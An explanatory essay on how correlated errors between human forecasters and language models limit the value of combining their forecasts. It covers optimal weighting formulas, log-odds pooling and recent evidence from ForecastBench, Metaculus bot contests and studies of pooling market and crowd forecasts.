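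The error correlation depends on the questions as well as the judges. The correlation between the manager's errors and the model's is 0 within the hard projects and 0 within the easy ones. When the firm combines the two groups, the correlation rises to about 0.16, although neither judge's answers have changed. A test with many questions that nobody gets wrong can therefore make a person and a model look more alike than they are on the questions that matter. Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, where a firm can tell them apart, partly avoids this problem.

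### An experiment with 27 programs

Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

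The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given each program's failure rate, this would have happened on only about 127 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities failed together too, so a shared classroom can't be the whole explanation. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Because of this mistake, one program failed 231 tests and a second program failed 37, all of which the first also failed.

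The programmers also mostly agreed on which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Littlewood and Miller's account. But the experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not generalize from it. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

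There is even less reason to expect independent errors from people and language models than from these programs, because the models learned from what people wrote. But a person and a model differ more from each other than two computer science students do, so there may be less overlap in which problems are hard for each. We can't tell from the theory which of these differences matters more.

### Readers of mammograms

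Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to breast screening, in which a specialist looks for signs of cancer on an X-ray and a computer tool marks features that deserve attention. The tool was an image-analysis program, not a language model. Even if the specialist searches the X-ray before seeing the marks, so that they can't influence the search, some cancers are hard for both to see. The probability that both miss a cancer is therefore the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. Newer tools have the same problem, and Amoei and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

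An example in the paper, with realistic but invented figures, shows why an average miss rate is a poor guide to which tool to buy. In it, 90 percent of cancers are easy to see and 10 percent are difficult. The tool misses 7 percent of the easy ones and 41 percent of the difficult ones, and specialists who use it miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the specialists' miss rate only to 18.7 percent. Making the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent, even though they are much rarer.

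Specialists usually notice easy cancers without the tool's help. They catch 82 percent of the easy cancers the tool misses, but only 10 percent of the difficult ones. Similarly, a new model that is better only at predicting straightforward projects may have a much better score but hardly improve a firm's decisions.

These figures don't show whether specialists missed a difficult cancer because they were reassured when the tool didn't mark it, or because the cancer was nearly invisible to everyone. Strigini and colleagues point out that some cases in any group labelled "difficult" will be harder than others, so people and machines may fail on the same cases even if the specialists ignore the tool.

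### The outcome that both forecasts share

Luck affects both judges, so it makes even unrelated errors correlate. With probability forecasts, this effect can swamp everything else. Suppose the true chance that a project finishes late is 50 percent. The manager's forecast is 0.5 + a and the model's is 0.5 + b, where a and b are unrelated mistakes that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome, y, is 1 if the project is late and 0 if it isn't. The errors are then

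- manager: (0.5 − y) + a
- model: (0.5 − y) + b

Both errors contain 0.5 − y, which has a variance of 0.25. The mistakes a and b have a variance of only 0.01 each. So the covariance of the two errors is 0.25 and the variance of each is 0.26, which makes their correlation 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though the manager's and the model's mistakes are unrelated.

The correlation would be 1 if the manager and the model had made identical mistakes, and still about 0.92 if their mistakes had been equal and opposite. With mistakes of this size, the correlation must therefore fall between 0.92 and 1 however the mistakes are related, and sampling error could easily hide differences within that range.

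One way around the problem is to compare the manager's and the model's forecasts with each other. Subtracting one forecast's error from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves a − b, which shows how far apart the forecasts are but not which is closer to the truth. The problem is also smaller when the outcome depends less on chance.

### What the forecasting data show

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and model errors in two collections of human forecasts. The first, ForecastBench, has questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as prices. They compared 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions with GPT-5's forecasts on the same questions, and the errors had a correlation of 0.963. The second collection covers 43 survey experiments in social science, on topics such as immigration and gender norms, where the task was to predict the size of each effect.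 There the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 mini was 0.216.

The first figure is almost exactly what the invented example gives for forecasters whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other.

The ForecastBench scores are also odd. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, so both apparently did far worse than answering 50 percent every time, which would score 0.25. A forecaster has to be confident and wrong very often to score that badly. When Byun and Wilder adjusted the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, the error fell to 0.154. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains why the original figure was so high.

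The outcomes may have been coded the wrong way round. One prompt told GPT-5 to "give an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. This more than halved its error, from 0.451 to 0.216, which is strange if the ordinary forecasts were any good. If the coding was reversed, the correlation of 0.963 is too high, because whenever the experts and GPT-5 were both rightly confident, the scoring recorded a large error for each. Alternatively, both may have given probabilities that were much too high on questions where the answer was usually no. Until somebody explains the scores, the correlation is a poor measure of how much the errors of people and models overlap.

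The survey experiments are better evidence. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0104 and the model's had 0.0285, and neither number looks strange. Luck should play a smaller part here because the outcome is a measured effect rather than a single event that either happens or doesn't. It still plays some part, since a different sample would have given a slightly different effect, and this adds to both the human and the model errors. The correlation of about 0.2 between those errors suggests that people didn't share most of the model's mistakes.

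### Asking a model to be different

If the trouble is that the model makes the same mistakes as people, an obvious remedy is to ask it not to. Byun and Wilder tried several ways of doing so. Their main results for the error correlation were:

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
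| Be contrarian | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from your own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |

Most of the instructions hardly changed the correlation, and on ForecastBench the prompt meant to correct human errors pushed it even closer to 1. Only the contrarian prompt made a large difference. On the survey experiments it made the correlation negative, which happened in none of the other 11 combinations of prompt and data. According to the paper's theory, a person can most easily be sure of gaining from a model when the correlation is negative.

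The gain was still small. On the survey experiments, the adjusted human forecasts had an error of 0.00524. Combining them with the model's ordinary forecasts lowered the error to 0.00510, and combining them with its contrarian forecasts lowered it to 0.00490, about 6 percent below the human forecasts alone. The model's own error rose from 0.0285 with the ordinary forecasts to 0.0351 with the contrarian ones. On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt cut the correlation by almost half but lowered the combined error only from 0.154 to 0.153.

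A manager who asks a model to argue against the usual view of a project will get a different forecast, but the request gives the model no new information about the project. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models to complement people, because prompting is unreliable.

A firm also can't safely assume that the overlap it has measured on one topic will hold on another. In a test described in the appendix, the researchers found the best weights for combining human and model forecasts using every topic but one, then applied those weights to the remaining topic. On immigration attitudes, this gave about six times the error of weights fitted to that topic. On other topics the weights from elsewhere did just as well as the fitted ones, and on some ForecastBench questions they did better. The results gave no simple way to predict on which topics they would do worse.

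### A second model or a person

The evidence so far suggests that a manager who wants a check on a model is usually better off asking a colleague than another model, though asking the model is cheaper. In the study of synthetic legal evidence, models' errors were much more correlated with each other than with people's. Amoei and colleagues report a similar result from Zöller and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other.

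That finding covers the whole set of cases and is based on written descriptions, which give physicians and models the same evidence. A physician who examines the patient would also have evidence the model lacks, so the difference might be greater in a clinic. It could also be smaller if tired physicians and models both struggle with unusual patients.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were individually accurate. A manager who checks one leading model against another from the same company will therefore probably learn less from the second than its accuracy suggests. The result for accurate models is more worrying, because it implies that models may become worse checks on each other as they improve.

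Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks at random among the three wrong ones, they will agree a third of the time. A higher rate means that both tend to choose the same particular wrong answers. This measure prevents two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong together, since two models that seldom fail on the same question could still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do.

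The models may also agree because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a more accurate model may be more likely to choose them, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Two good students who narrowly miss a hard question often give the same answer without having copied or had the same teacher. Including people would make the comparison more informative, since human experts might choose the same wrong answers that accurate models do.

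In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscience experts and language models the same questions, from a test called BrainBench. According to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), each question shows two versions of a recent journal article's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. Experts choose the version they think is real. For a model, the researchers calculate how predictable each version's wording is, given what the model has learned about which words tend to follow others, and count the more predictable version as the model's choice.

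The models were more accurate than the experts, and a model that Luo and colleagues had trained further on neuroscience papers was more accurate still. Accuracy alone does not show how much the models' mistakes overlap with the experts'.

There is some reason to expect models to make different mistakes from people, because they can do the task differently. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, models trained on scientific text with the order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. People don't learn neuroscience by reading papers backward, so a model can evidently reach the right answer by a method that people don't use. But a different method doesn't guarantee different errors, since the programmers who forgot about 180 degrees had written different programs that still failed on the same tests.

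It also matters to the manager whether the model makes the same mistake. Suppose both are wrong about which of four suppliers will deliver late. If they named different suppliers, the disagreement at least gives the manager a reason to look again, but if they named the same one, the model's answer only makes the manager more confident. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so comparing their answers can't show that both are wrong.

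## When two correlated forecasts beat the better one

Numerical forecasts, unlike yes-or-no answers, can be averaged, and the average may be closer to the truth than either forecast. Suppose a manager and a language model forecast how many days late each project will finish. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their typical errors, measured by standard deviation, are 14 days for the model and 21 for the manager. If the model is 10 days too high on a project and the manager is 10 days too low, their average is exactly right. If the model is 10 days too high and the manager is 20 days too high, their average is 15 days too high, which is worse than the model's forecast alone. The correlation between their errors determines how often each case occurs.

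### The best weights

In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best way to weight two such forecasts. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits them with the first general analysis, though an earlier author had published an example in which an average was more accurate than either of the forecasts it combined.

Let w be the weight on the worse forecaster, here the manager, which leaves 1 − w for the model. Let k be the manager's typical error divided by the model's, here 1.5, and let r be the error correlation. The error variance of the combined forecast, as a multiple of the model's own error variance, is

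(1 − w)² + w²k² + 2w(1 − w)rk

The last term is the price of making the same mistakes. The whole expression is lowest when

w = (1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk)

The denominator can't be negative, so the manager's forecast gets a positive weight only if r is below 1/k. With the best weight, the combined forecast's error variance is lower than the model's by the fraction (1 − rk)²/(1 + k² − 2rk). A plain average (w = 1/2) beats the model alone only if r is below (3 − k²)/(2k).

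For k = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.25. The last two columns below give the change in error variance compared with using the model alone:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the manager | With the best weight | With a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −31% | −19% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −3.6% | +19% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0% | +31% |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | −4.7% | +41% |

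At a correlation of 0.5, the manager's forecasts add only a little useful information. The best combination lowers the typical error from 14 days to about 13.7, while a plain average raises it to about 15.3.

With the right weights, a combination of two forecasts is never worse than the better one, a result that *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university lecture notes, labels "Diversification Pays". A plain average can be worse, though it always helps when the two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are not identical. When the manager's typical error is more than about 1.73 times the model's, averaging helps only if their errors are negatively correlated, and at three times it can't help at all. Improving the model can therefore make averaging harmful, even if the manager's accuracy doesn't change.

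Suppose the manager copied the model's forecast and then adjusted it at random. The manager's errors would be larger than the model's, and their correlation with the model's errors would be exactly 1/k, the threshold. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) points out that a forecast that is only another forecast plus noise should get no weight. The manager's forecast should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below 1/k.

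A firm could also ask more models. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, shows that the error variance of an average of N forecasts is 1/N times their average variance plus (N − 1)/N times their average covariance. With ten forecasts, 90 percent of the weight falls on the covariance. If ten equally accurate models have error correlations of 0.7, their average has 73 percent of the error variance of one model, and adding more such models cannot bring it below 70 percent. Combining one model with a single manager could bring it down to 69 percent with optimal weights, even if the manager's typical error were 50 percent larger than the model's, provided their errors were uncorrelated.

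### Negative weights

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the manager's forecast is about −0.24. If the model forecasts a delay of 10 days and the manager forecasts 20, the combined forecast is about 7.6 days, lower than both.

When errors are this closely related, the manager and the model usually miss in the same direction, and the manager usually misses by more. If the manager's forecast is well above the model's, both are probably too high, and the gap between them indicates how far to correct. So the manager's forecast is useful even though the firm moves away from it.

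The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and k. If the true correlation were 0.6, the best weight on the manager would be about +0.07, and the firm should have moved slightly toward the manager. Radchenko and colleagues show that the weights are least stable when two forecasts are almost equally accurate and almost perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.98, for instance, the best weight on the manager is −0.65 if the manager's errors are 5 percent larger than the model's, and 1.70 if they are 5 percent smaller.

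Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this tends to improve the combined forecast because it steadies the weights, although zero isn't special as a cutoff. In forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, a cutoff chosen to suit the data gave results more than 10 percent better than equal weights for inflation and more than 20 percent better for unemployment.

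### A bias that both share

The formulas assume that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both share, because the error of an average is the average of the errors, as Käso shows. Suppose the manager and the model both take official schedules at face value, and projects finish an average of 12 days later than those schedules imply. Any weighted average of their forecasts whose weights add up to one will then be 12 days too optimistic on average. Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel.

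A shared bias doesn't affect the error correlation, which measures only how the errors vary around their averages. Two forecasters who are both 12 days too optimistic on average can have an error correlation of 0. Comparing their past forecasts with outcomes would show the bias, and adding 12 days to new forecasts would correct it. Thirty past projects would be enough to estimate the model's bias to within about 5 days, which is accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

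### Weights learned from few outcomes

A firm doesn't know k and r, so it has to estimate the weights from past projects. Forecasters have repeatedly found that estimated weights do worse than a plain average. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, credits Stock and Watson with naming this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data.

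Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show what those errors cost. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts that it combines, the variance of the combined forecast rises by

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

For the manager and the model, with k = 1.5 and r = 0.5, error in estimating the weight cancels the entire 3.6 percent gain once the standard deviation of the estimated weight reaches 0.14, which is as large as the best weight. If the forecast errors are normally distributed and the firm fits the weight by ordinary regression, it needs about 30 past projects for the combined forecast to match the model alone.

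Equal weights are hardest to beat when the forecasters are about equally good. Suppose the manager's typical error is only 10 percent larger than the model's, with the correlation still at 0.5. The best weight on the manager is then about 0.41, but a plain average, which requires no estimation, has an error variance only about 1 percent higher. The firm would need more than 80 past projects before it could expect estimated weights to do better than the average, and by then it would probably be using a different model. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which the best weight is exactly one half and estimating it can only add noise.

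Equal weights are still not a safe default. When the manager's typical error is 1.5 times the model's, a plain average has an error variance 19 percent higher than the model's, and even a dozen past projects would give reason to lean toward the model. Smith and Wallis support a common compromise, weighting the forecasters by accuracy and ignoring the correlation. Here the manager gets a weight of 1/(1 + k²), or 0.31, and the combined forecast has an error variance about 1 percent higher than the model's.

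### What a disagreement is worth

Luck can bring the error correlation of two probability forecasts close to 1 even when the second forecast is useful. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.96, but the two forecasters were equally accurate, so the threshold was 1. Averaging their forecasts would have improved the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.255. A forecaster who knew the true chances would have scored 0.25, so averaging would have removed half of the avoidable error.

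A more direct test uses the disagreements between the forecasts. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start with an existing forecast, g, and ask whether a second forecast, f, can improve it. Let y be the outcome, d = f − g the disagreement, and e = g − y the error of the existing forecast. If a firm moves the existing forecast by a fraction λ of the way toward the second one, the new error is e + λd, and the expected Brier score is

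E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

Here E means the average over all questions. The second forecast helps when E[de] is negative, that is, when it tends to be higher than the first on questions where the first is too low. The best correction and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

improvement = E[de]² / E[d²]

If E[de] is zero, the disagreements contain no usable information about the first forecast's errors, and any move toward the second forecast makes the score worse. If E[de] is positive, the firm should move away from the second forecast, which amounts to giving it a negative weight. When g is the better of two unbiased forecasts, λ equals Bates and Granger's w and is positive under the same condition, r < 1/k.

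Suppose the manager gives every project a 60 percent chance of finishing late. The model gives half of them 90 percent and the other half 30 percent. In the first group 70 percent finish late, and in the second 50 percent do. The model is the worse forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.27 against the manager's 0.24, but its forecasts differ from the manager's in the right direction. The two forecasts always differ by 0.3, so E[d²] is 0.09. The manager is 10 points too low on average in the first group and 10 points too high in the second, so E[de] is −0.03. The best correction moves the manager's forecasts a third of the way toward the model's, to 70 and 50 percent, which lowers the Brier score to 0.23.

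The model in this example is badly overconfident, and a firm that relied on it alone would be worse off. The same was true of the models that Tiwari and colleagues tested on 4,974 real questions. Every model was less accurate than the forecasts it helped to improve.

The best correction can also differ between kinds of questions. Suppose λ should be 0.6 for construction projects and 0 for software projects, the two are equally common, and the disagreements are as large as in the example above. The best single correction for both would be 0.3. Separate corrections would improve the Brier score by a further 0.09 × 0.3², or about 0.008, nearly as much as the whole gain in the example. But each correction would be estimated from only half of the firm's past projects.

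### Evidence that both have used

With positive weights, a combined forecast always falls between the two it combines, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. If the manager and the model each have private evidence that a project will be late, someone with all the evidence would be more confident than either.

Log-odds make this easy to calculate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and higher chances have positive log-odds. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

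Suppose a project starts at even odds of being late. The manager and the model both know how such projects usually go, and this shared evidence adds 1.0 to the log-odds. The manager also knows that a key engineer is leaving, which adds 0.7, and the model can draw on similar cases that the manager can't, which adds 0.5.

| Forecast | Log-odds | Chance that the project is late |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 85% |
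| Model alone | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1.6 | 83% |
| All evidence counted once | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.2 | 90% |
| Sum of the two log-odds | 3.2 | 96% |

The average counts the shared evidence in full but each piece of private evidence at half weight, while the sum counts the private evidence in full but the shared evidence twice. Someone who commits correlation neglect, treating the two forecasts as independent, will arrive at 96 percent.

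Wallis describes a solution that Granger proposed to a similar problem in 1989. It adds up the forecasts, then subtracts what the shared evidence alone would imply, once for each forecaster after the first. For the manager and the model, that gives log-odds of 1.7 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.2, or a probability of 90 percent. Granger's method was for forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, but it also works for log-odds because evidence adds up there too. If projects don't start at even odds, the base rate counts as shared evidence, since both forecasters have already used it.

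But nobody observes the shared part on its own. For this reason, Kim, Lim and Shaw did not attempt a fully efficient forecast in their work on financial analysts, which Wallis cites. The firm could ask a model for a forecast based only on documents that both have seen, although the answer would still draw on the model's training. It would often be simpler for the manager to tell the model about the engineer and ask again.

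Some evidence suggests that averages lean too heavily on public information. Wallis reports a study by Crowe (2010) of averaged growth forecasts for 38 countries. A correction that Crowe estimated from 1989 to 2006 would have reduced the typical error of the forecasts for 2007 and 2008 by about 5 percent.

### Moving the average away from 50 percent

A common shortcut is to average the forecasts and then move the result away from 50 percent. On the log-odds scale, this means multiplying the average by a number greater than 1. In the example, multiplying 1.6 by 1.375 gives 2.2, the right answer. The shortcut can help because an average of two calibrated forecasts is too cautious when each rests on some private evidence. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) reports that weighted averages are usually the preferred way to combine probability forecasts, but researchers have also found theoretical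 shortcomings in them.

The right multiplier depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. It is 2 for two forecasters who start at even odds and share no evidence, and it falls to 1 if they share all of it, when any higher multiplier would make the average overconfident. Suppose the firm has settled on 1.375, and the manager then starts pasting all project news into the prompt. The prompt now includes the news about the engineer, so the model's log-odds are 2.2, while the manager's are still 1.7. The adjusted average comes to about 94 percent, though the evidence still supports only 90. The adjusted average can also be too high or too low when the forecasters are already overconfident, because the multiplier makes it more extreme.

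The multiplier also overcounts news that reaches everyone. Suppose the manager and the model both learn that a supplier has gone bankrupt, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds of each forecast. A plain average also rises by 1.0, as it should, so the result is the same whether the forecasters combine their views before or after the news. According to Wallis, the statisticians Genest and Zidek considered this the most compelling reason for averaging on such a scale. With the multiplier, the combined forecast rises by 1.375, which is 0.375 too much.

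The adjustment can even move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the shared evidence is still 1.0, but the manager has private evidence of −0.8 and the model has private evidence of −0.6. The manager's forecast is then 55 percent and the model's is 60. Their average is about 57 percent, and moving it away from 50 raises it to 60. But counting all the evidence once gives log-odds of −0.4, or only a 40 percent chance of a delay. Each forecaster has private evidence against a delay that the other lacks, but neither has enough to outweigh the shared evidence alone. No multiplier greater than 1 can fix this, because it can't move a forecast from above 50 percent to below it.

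### When nobody knows how good the model is

All of these methods require some knowledge of the model's track record, which people often lack because the model or the task is new. Byun and Wilder ask when someone without that knowledge can still be sure of benefiting from the model's forecasts.

Let θ be the quantity to forecast, H the person's forecast, and A the model's. Byun and Wilder assume at first that all three are normally distributed, with H scaled so that it is the best forecast the person can make alone. The person knows how accurate H is and how strongly H and A are correlated, but not how closely A tracks the truth. This assumption is plausible when forecasts are quick to collect and outcomes are slow or expensive to observe. A manager can collect a hundred forecasts from a model in an afternoon and compare them with their own, but may wait a year to find out which were right.

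The person adds some positive multiple of A to H, and wants this to reduce the mean squared error in every case that they consider possible. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that they consider possible, and let γ be the highest covariance between the two forecasts' errors. The person can be sure of an improvement if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

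The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. In words, the errors that the person and the model have in common must be smaller than the model's minimum skill multiplied by the person's own noisiness. For a rule of this form, the guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is

(δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H) − γ)² / Var(A)

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any positive minimum skill is enough. The condition becomes stricter as γ increases. In one of Byun and Wilder's simulations, with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the model's.

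A step in the proof allows a simpler version. The person already knows the covariance between H and A, so the worse the model tracks the truth, the more of that covariance must come from shared errors. Substituting this into the condition reduces it to

δ > Cov(H, A)

The person needs to be sure that the model's forecasts covary more with the truth than with the person's own forecasts. Otherwise, the model's forecasts may mostly repeat the person's mistakes.

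Suppose delays have a variance of 100 (in squared days), the manager's forecasts have a variance of 40, and the manager's mean squared error is therefore 60. The model's forecasts have a variance of 50 and a covariance of 25 with the manager's. If the manager is sure that the model's covariance with the truth is at least 30, adding a tenth of the model's forecast to the manager's is guaranteed to lower the error to 59.5 or less. If the manager is sure only that this covariance is at least 20, the manager can't be sure that any positive weight on the model's forecast will lower the error, even if the true covariance is 45.

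The condition almost disappears when the manager knows the model's quality. A manager who knew that the covariance was 45 would add four tenths of the model's forecast and lower the error to 52. The model's forecast would be worth using at any known covariance other than 25, although below 25 its weight would be negative. So the same forecasts can be clearly useful to one manager and unsafe for an equally skilled manager who hasn't seen the model's record.

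A second forecast can be worth using even when it isn't guaranteed to help. If someone thinks the covariance is equally likely to be 20 or 45, they can't be sure of gaining, but the average is 32.5, so a small positive weight should help on average. For a manager who makes many small decisions, that is probably reason enough to use the model. A worst-case guarantee makes more sense when one bad decision could ruin the firm. Byun and Wilder's condition also assumes that people know how accurate their own forecasts are, but few managers keep the records they would need to work this out.

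Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project that is worth its cost only if it is likely enough to succeed. Their rule uses a low and a high estimate of the chance of success, chosen so that the true chance lies between them if the assumptions about the model hold. The person funds the project if even the low estimate justifies the cost, rejects it if even the high estimate doesn't, and otherwise ignores the model and follows their own judgment. As the shared errors grow, the rule lets the model's estimates safely override the person's judgment in fewer cases.

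## What pooling human and model forecasts has gained

Averaging is safest when two forecasters are about equally accurate, as the best people and the best AI systems now seem to be on questions about public events. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In an earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, gave Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

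If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. A test like this can miss a real difference, so "parity" here means only that nobody has shown a gap.

The human scores are also dated, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

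Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem because people and bots (programs that forecast with language models) answer the same questions in the same few days. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. On each question, the bot team's score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In other words, they gave the actual outcomes about 1 percent less probability than the professionals did, a difference that chance could easily explain (one-sided p = 0.247). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. In summer 2026, they scored −0.26, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which is as close to a tie as such a contest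 is likely to get (two-sided p = 0.935).

Individual professionals kept more of a lead over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026.

### The pool that nobody has scored

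Nobody appears to have published a score for the professionals and the bots pooled together, although the forecasts exist.

The scoring rule limits how badly a pool could have done. The logarithm of the average of two probabilities is never lower than the average of their logarithms, so averaging the two teams' forecasts can't score worse than halfway between them. At worst, a pool would have finished about 0.6 points behind the professionals in the spring and about 0.1 points behind them in the summer.

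The pool would have beaten the midpoint of the two teams' scores by an amount that depends on how far the teams disagreed. The width of the spring interval implies that the bots' score typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, so the teams' probabilities for the actual outcome usually differed by a factor of no more than about 1.2. With disagreements of that size, averaging would have gained roughly half a point over the midpoint, and the mixed team would have finished about level with the professionals and a point ahead of the bots.

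This calculation is rough, and better weights might have done more. But it suggests that pooling two very good forecasters may help little, because they agree most of the time and leave few disagreements to exploit.

### Weak models that improve a crowd

The most detailed evidence on pooling comes from much weaker models. Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast. The forecast came from a prediction market, where people bet on events, for 2,941 questions and from a forecasting crowd for 1,513. The other 520 forecasts came from statistical models, so they aren't evidence about human forecasting.

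The researchers then asked two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family for their own forecasts. All four are open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The researchers gave each model the question, the rules for settling it and the date, but not the existing forecast or web access.

The pooled forecast is a weighted sum of all five forecasts. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. To set them, the researchers went through the questions in order of date. For each one, they found the weights that gave the lowest squared error on earlier questions with known outcomes, with a small penalty on large weights. They did this once for all sources together and once for the question's own source, such as a particular market, and then mixed the two sets of weights. If the source has n settled questions, its own weights count for

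n / (n + 50)

and the general weights count for the rest. A source with 50 settled questions gets an even mix, while one with 450 relies 90 percent on its own record. This keeps a source with a short history from getting erratic weights. Finally, the researchers adjusted the pooled forecasts to match how often events had happened after similar forecasts in the past. They made a similar adjustment to the existing forecasts, so that the pool would get no credit for merely fixing their calibration.

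| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, adjusted | 0.0757 | |
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Best pool of the four models | 0.0873 | 15.30% worse |
| Everything pooled, same weights for all sources | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Everything pooled, weights adapted to each source | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

The 95 percent interval for the last figure runs from 1.80 to 4.90 percent. More elaborate methods, which could also account for factors such as how much the models disagreed with one another, did not do detectably better.

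A gain of 3.35 percent is a drop of about 0.0025 in the Brier score. A forecaster who was 5 percentage points away from the true probability on every question would gain the same amount by removing that error. The improvement is modest, but it came from models that would have been poor replacements for the crowd.

### Bigger crowds leave less to add

On the 4,454 questions where the existing forecast came from people, the gain was 0.0023, or about 3.6 percent. It varied widely between sources:

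| Source | Questions | Gain in Brier score | 95% interval | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.00038 | −0.00010 to 0.00086 | 0.6 |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.00371 | 0.00236 to 0.00506 | 5.1 |
| ForecastBench (crowd) | 912 | 0.00305 | 0.00175 to 0.00435 | 5.2 |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.00477 | 0.00282 to 0.00672 | 6.7 |

On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the models may have added nothing. The pool also improved on the statistical forecasts by 2.7 percent overall, but the gain was clear for only one of those five sources, a collection of economic data.

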